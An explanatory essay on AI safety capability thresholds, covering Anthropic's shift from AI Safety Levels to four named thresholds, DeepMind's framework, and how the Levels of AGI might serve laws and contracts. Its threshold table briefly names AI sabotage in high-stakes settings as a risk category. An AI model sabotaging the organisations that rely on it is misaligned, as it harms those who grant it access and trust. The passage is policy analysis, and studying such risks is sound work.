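Anthropic has based its safety policy on dangerous AI abilities since September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were inspired by the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level matched certain abilities with the precautions they required.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, including filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but its policy required them unless the model was clearly below the threshold. That threshold was based on how much a model might help someone build a weapon rather than on how it ranked among chemists.

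In March 2025 Anthropic had already noted that thresholds for dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels. A model can be close to one threshold and far from another. The term ASL now describes only the safeguards already in place, and the current policy lists four separate thresholds:

| Threshold | What an AI system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use one |
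| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a well-funded team |
| Sabotage in high-stakes settings | Have enough ability, access and independence to make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

Three of the four definitions mention people, but only as the people the system would help or replace, so nobody has to calculate a percentile. The sabotage threshold also depends on how much an organisation relies on the system and what it lets the system access, so the same model could cross the threshold at one company but not at another. The Levels of AGI do not reflect such differences because they rate a system's potential rather than its deployment.

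These thresholds can be as hard to measure as percentiles. To double the pace of progress, AI has to help produce two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It revised the wording in April and again in July.

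On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

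This seriously challenges the mapping from levels to risks. If systems with an Emerging floor can double the pace of AI research, one of AI's largest expected effects will arrive well before Exceptional AGI. The mapping could still be right if the models that achieve this have a much higher floor than today's public ones.

Google DeepMind also uses thresholds for particular threats when it decides which safeguards a model needs. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

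### Laws, contracts and exact ratings

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted safety policies of this kind since 2023, and that these policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. It is unclear whether any law or contract uses the Levels of AGI. The OECD examined them, criticised the top level and developed its own scales.

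A law based on the levels would have to specify what Morris and colleagues left open, including the tasks, the comparison group and the share of tasks a system must pass. Companies would have an interest in each decision. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could force it to add expensive safeguards or pause development.

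A company could lower its model's percentile rating without hiding any results by arguing for a stronger comparison group. GPT-4's bar exam score drops from about the 90th percentile to just below the 50th if the comparison group changes from February test takers to people who passed. A company could argue for the stronger group to avoid regulation, or for the weaker one to advertise AGI.

Most uses of the levels don't need that much precision:

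| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Explaining what someone means by "AGI" | The names and definitions of the levels |
| Setting the scope of a research plan | A rough level |
| Deciding how much autonomy to give a system | Its error rate on the task, and the cost of a mistake |
| Forecasting job losses | Results and costs for each part of a job |
| Deciding when to add safeguards | Tests of particular dangerous abilities, with a margin for error |
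| Triggering a payment or legal duty when AGI arrives | An exact overall rating that all sides accept |

Researchers can plan for a system using only its approximate level, such as somewhere around Level 4, and a company can add safeguards before it is sure that a model needs them. But a contract that ties a payment to AGI needs a definite answer about whether AGI has been reached, because the payment is either due or not. Testing contract drafting properly might cost roughly $1.2 million, and at that rate a rating based on 100 similar tasks would cost about $120 million. The two sides could avoid most of that expense, and many of the arguments, by tying the payment to an agreed success rate on a specific set of jobs instead of to AGI.
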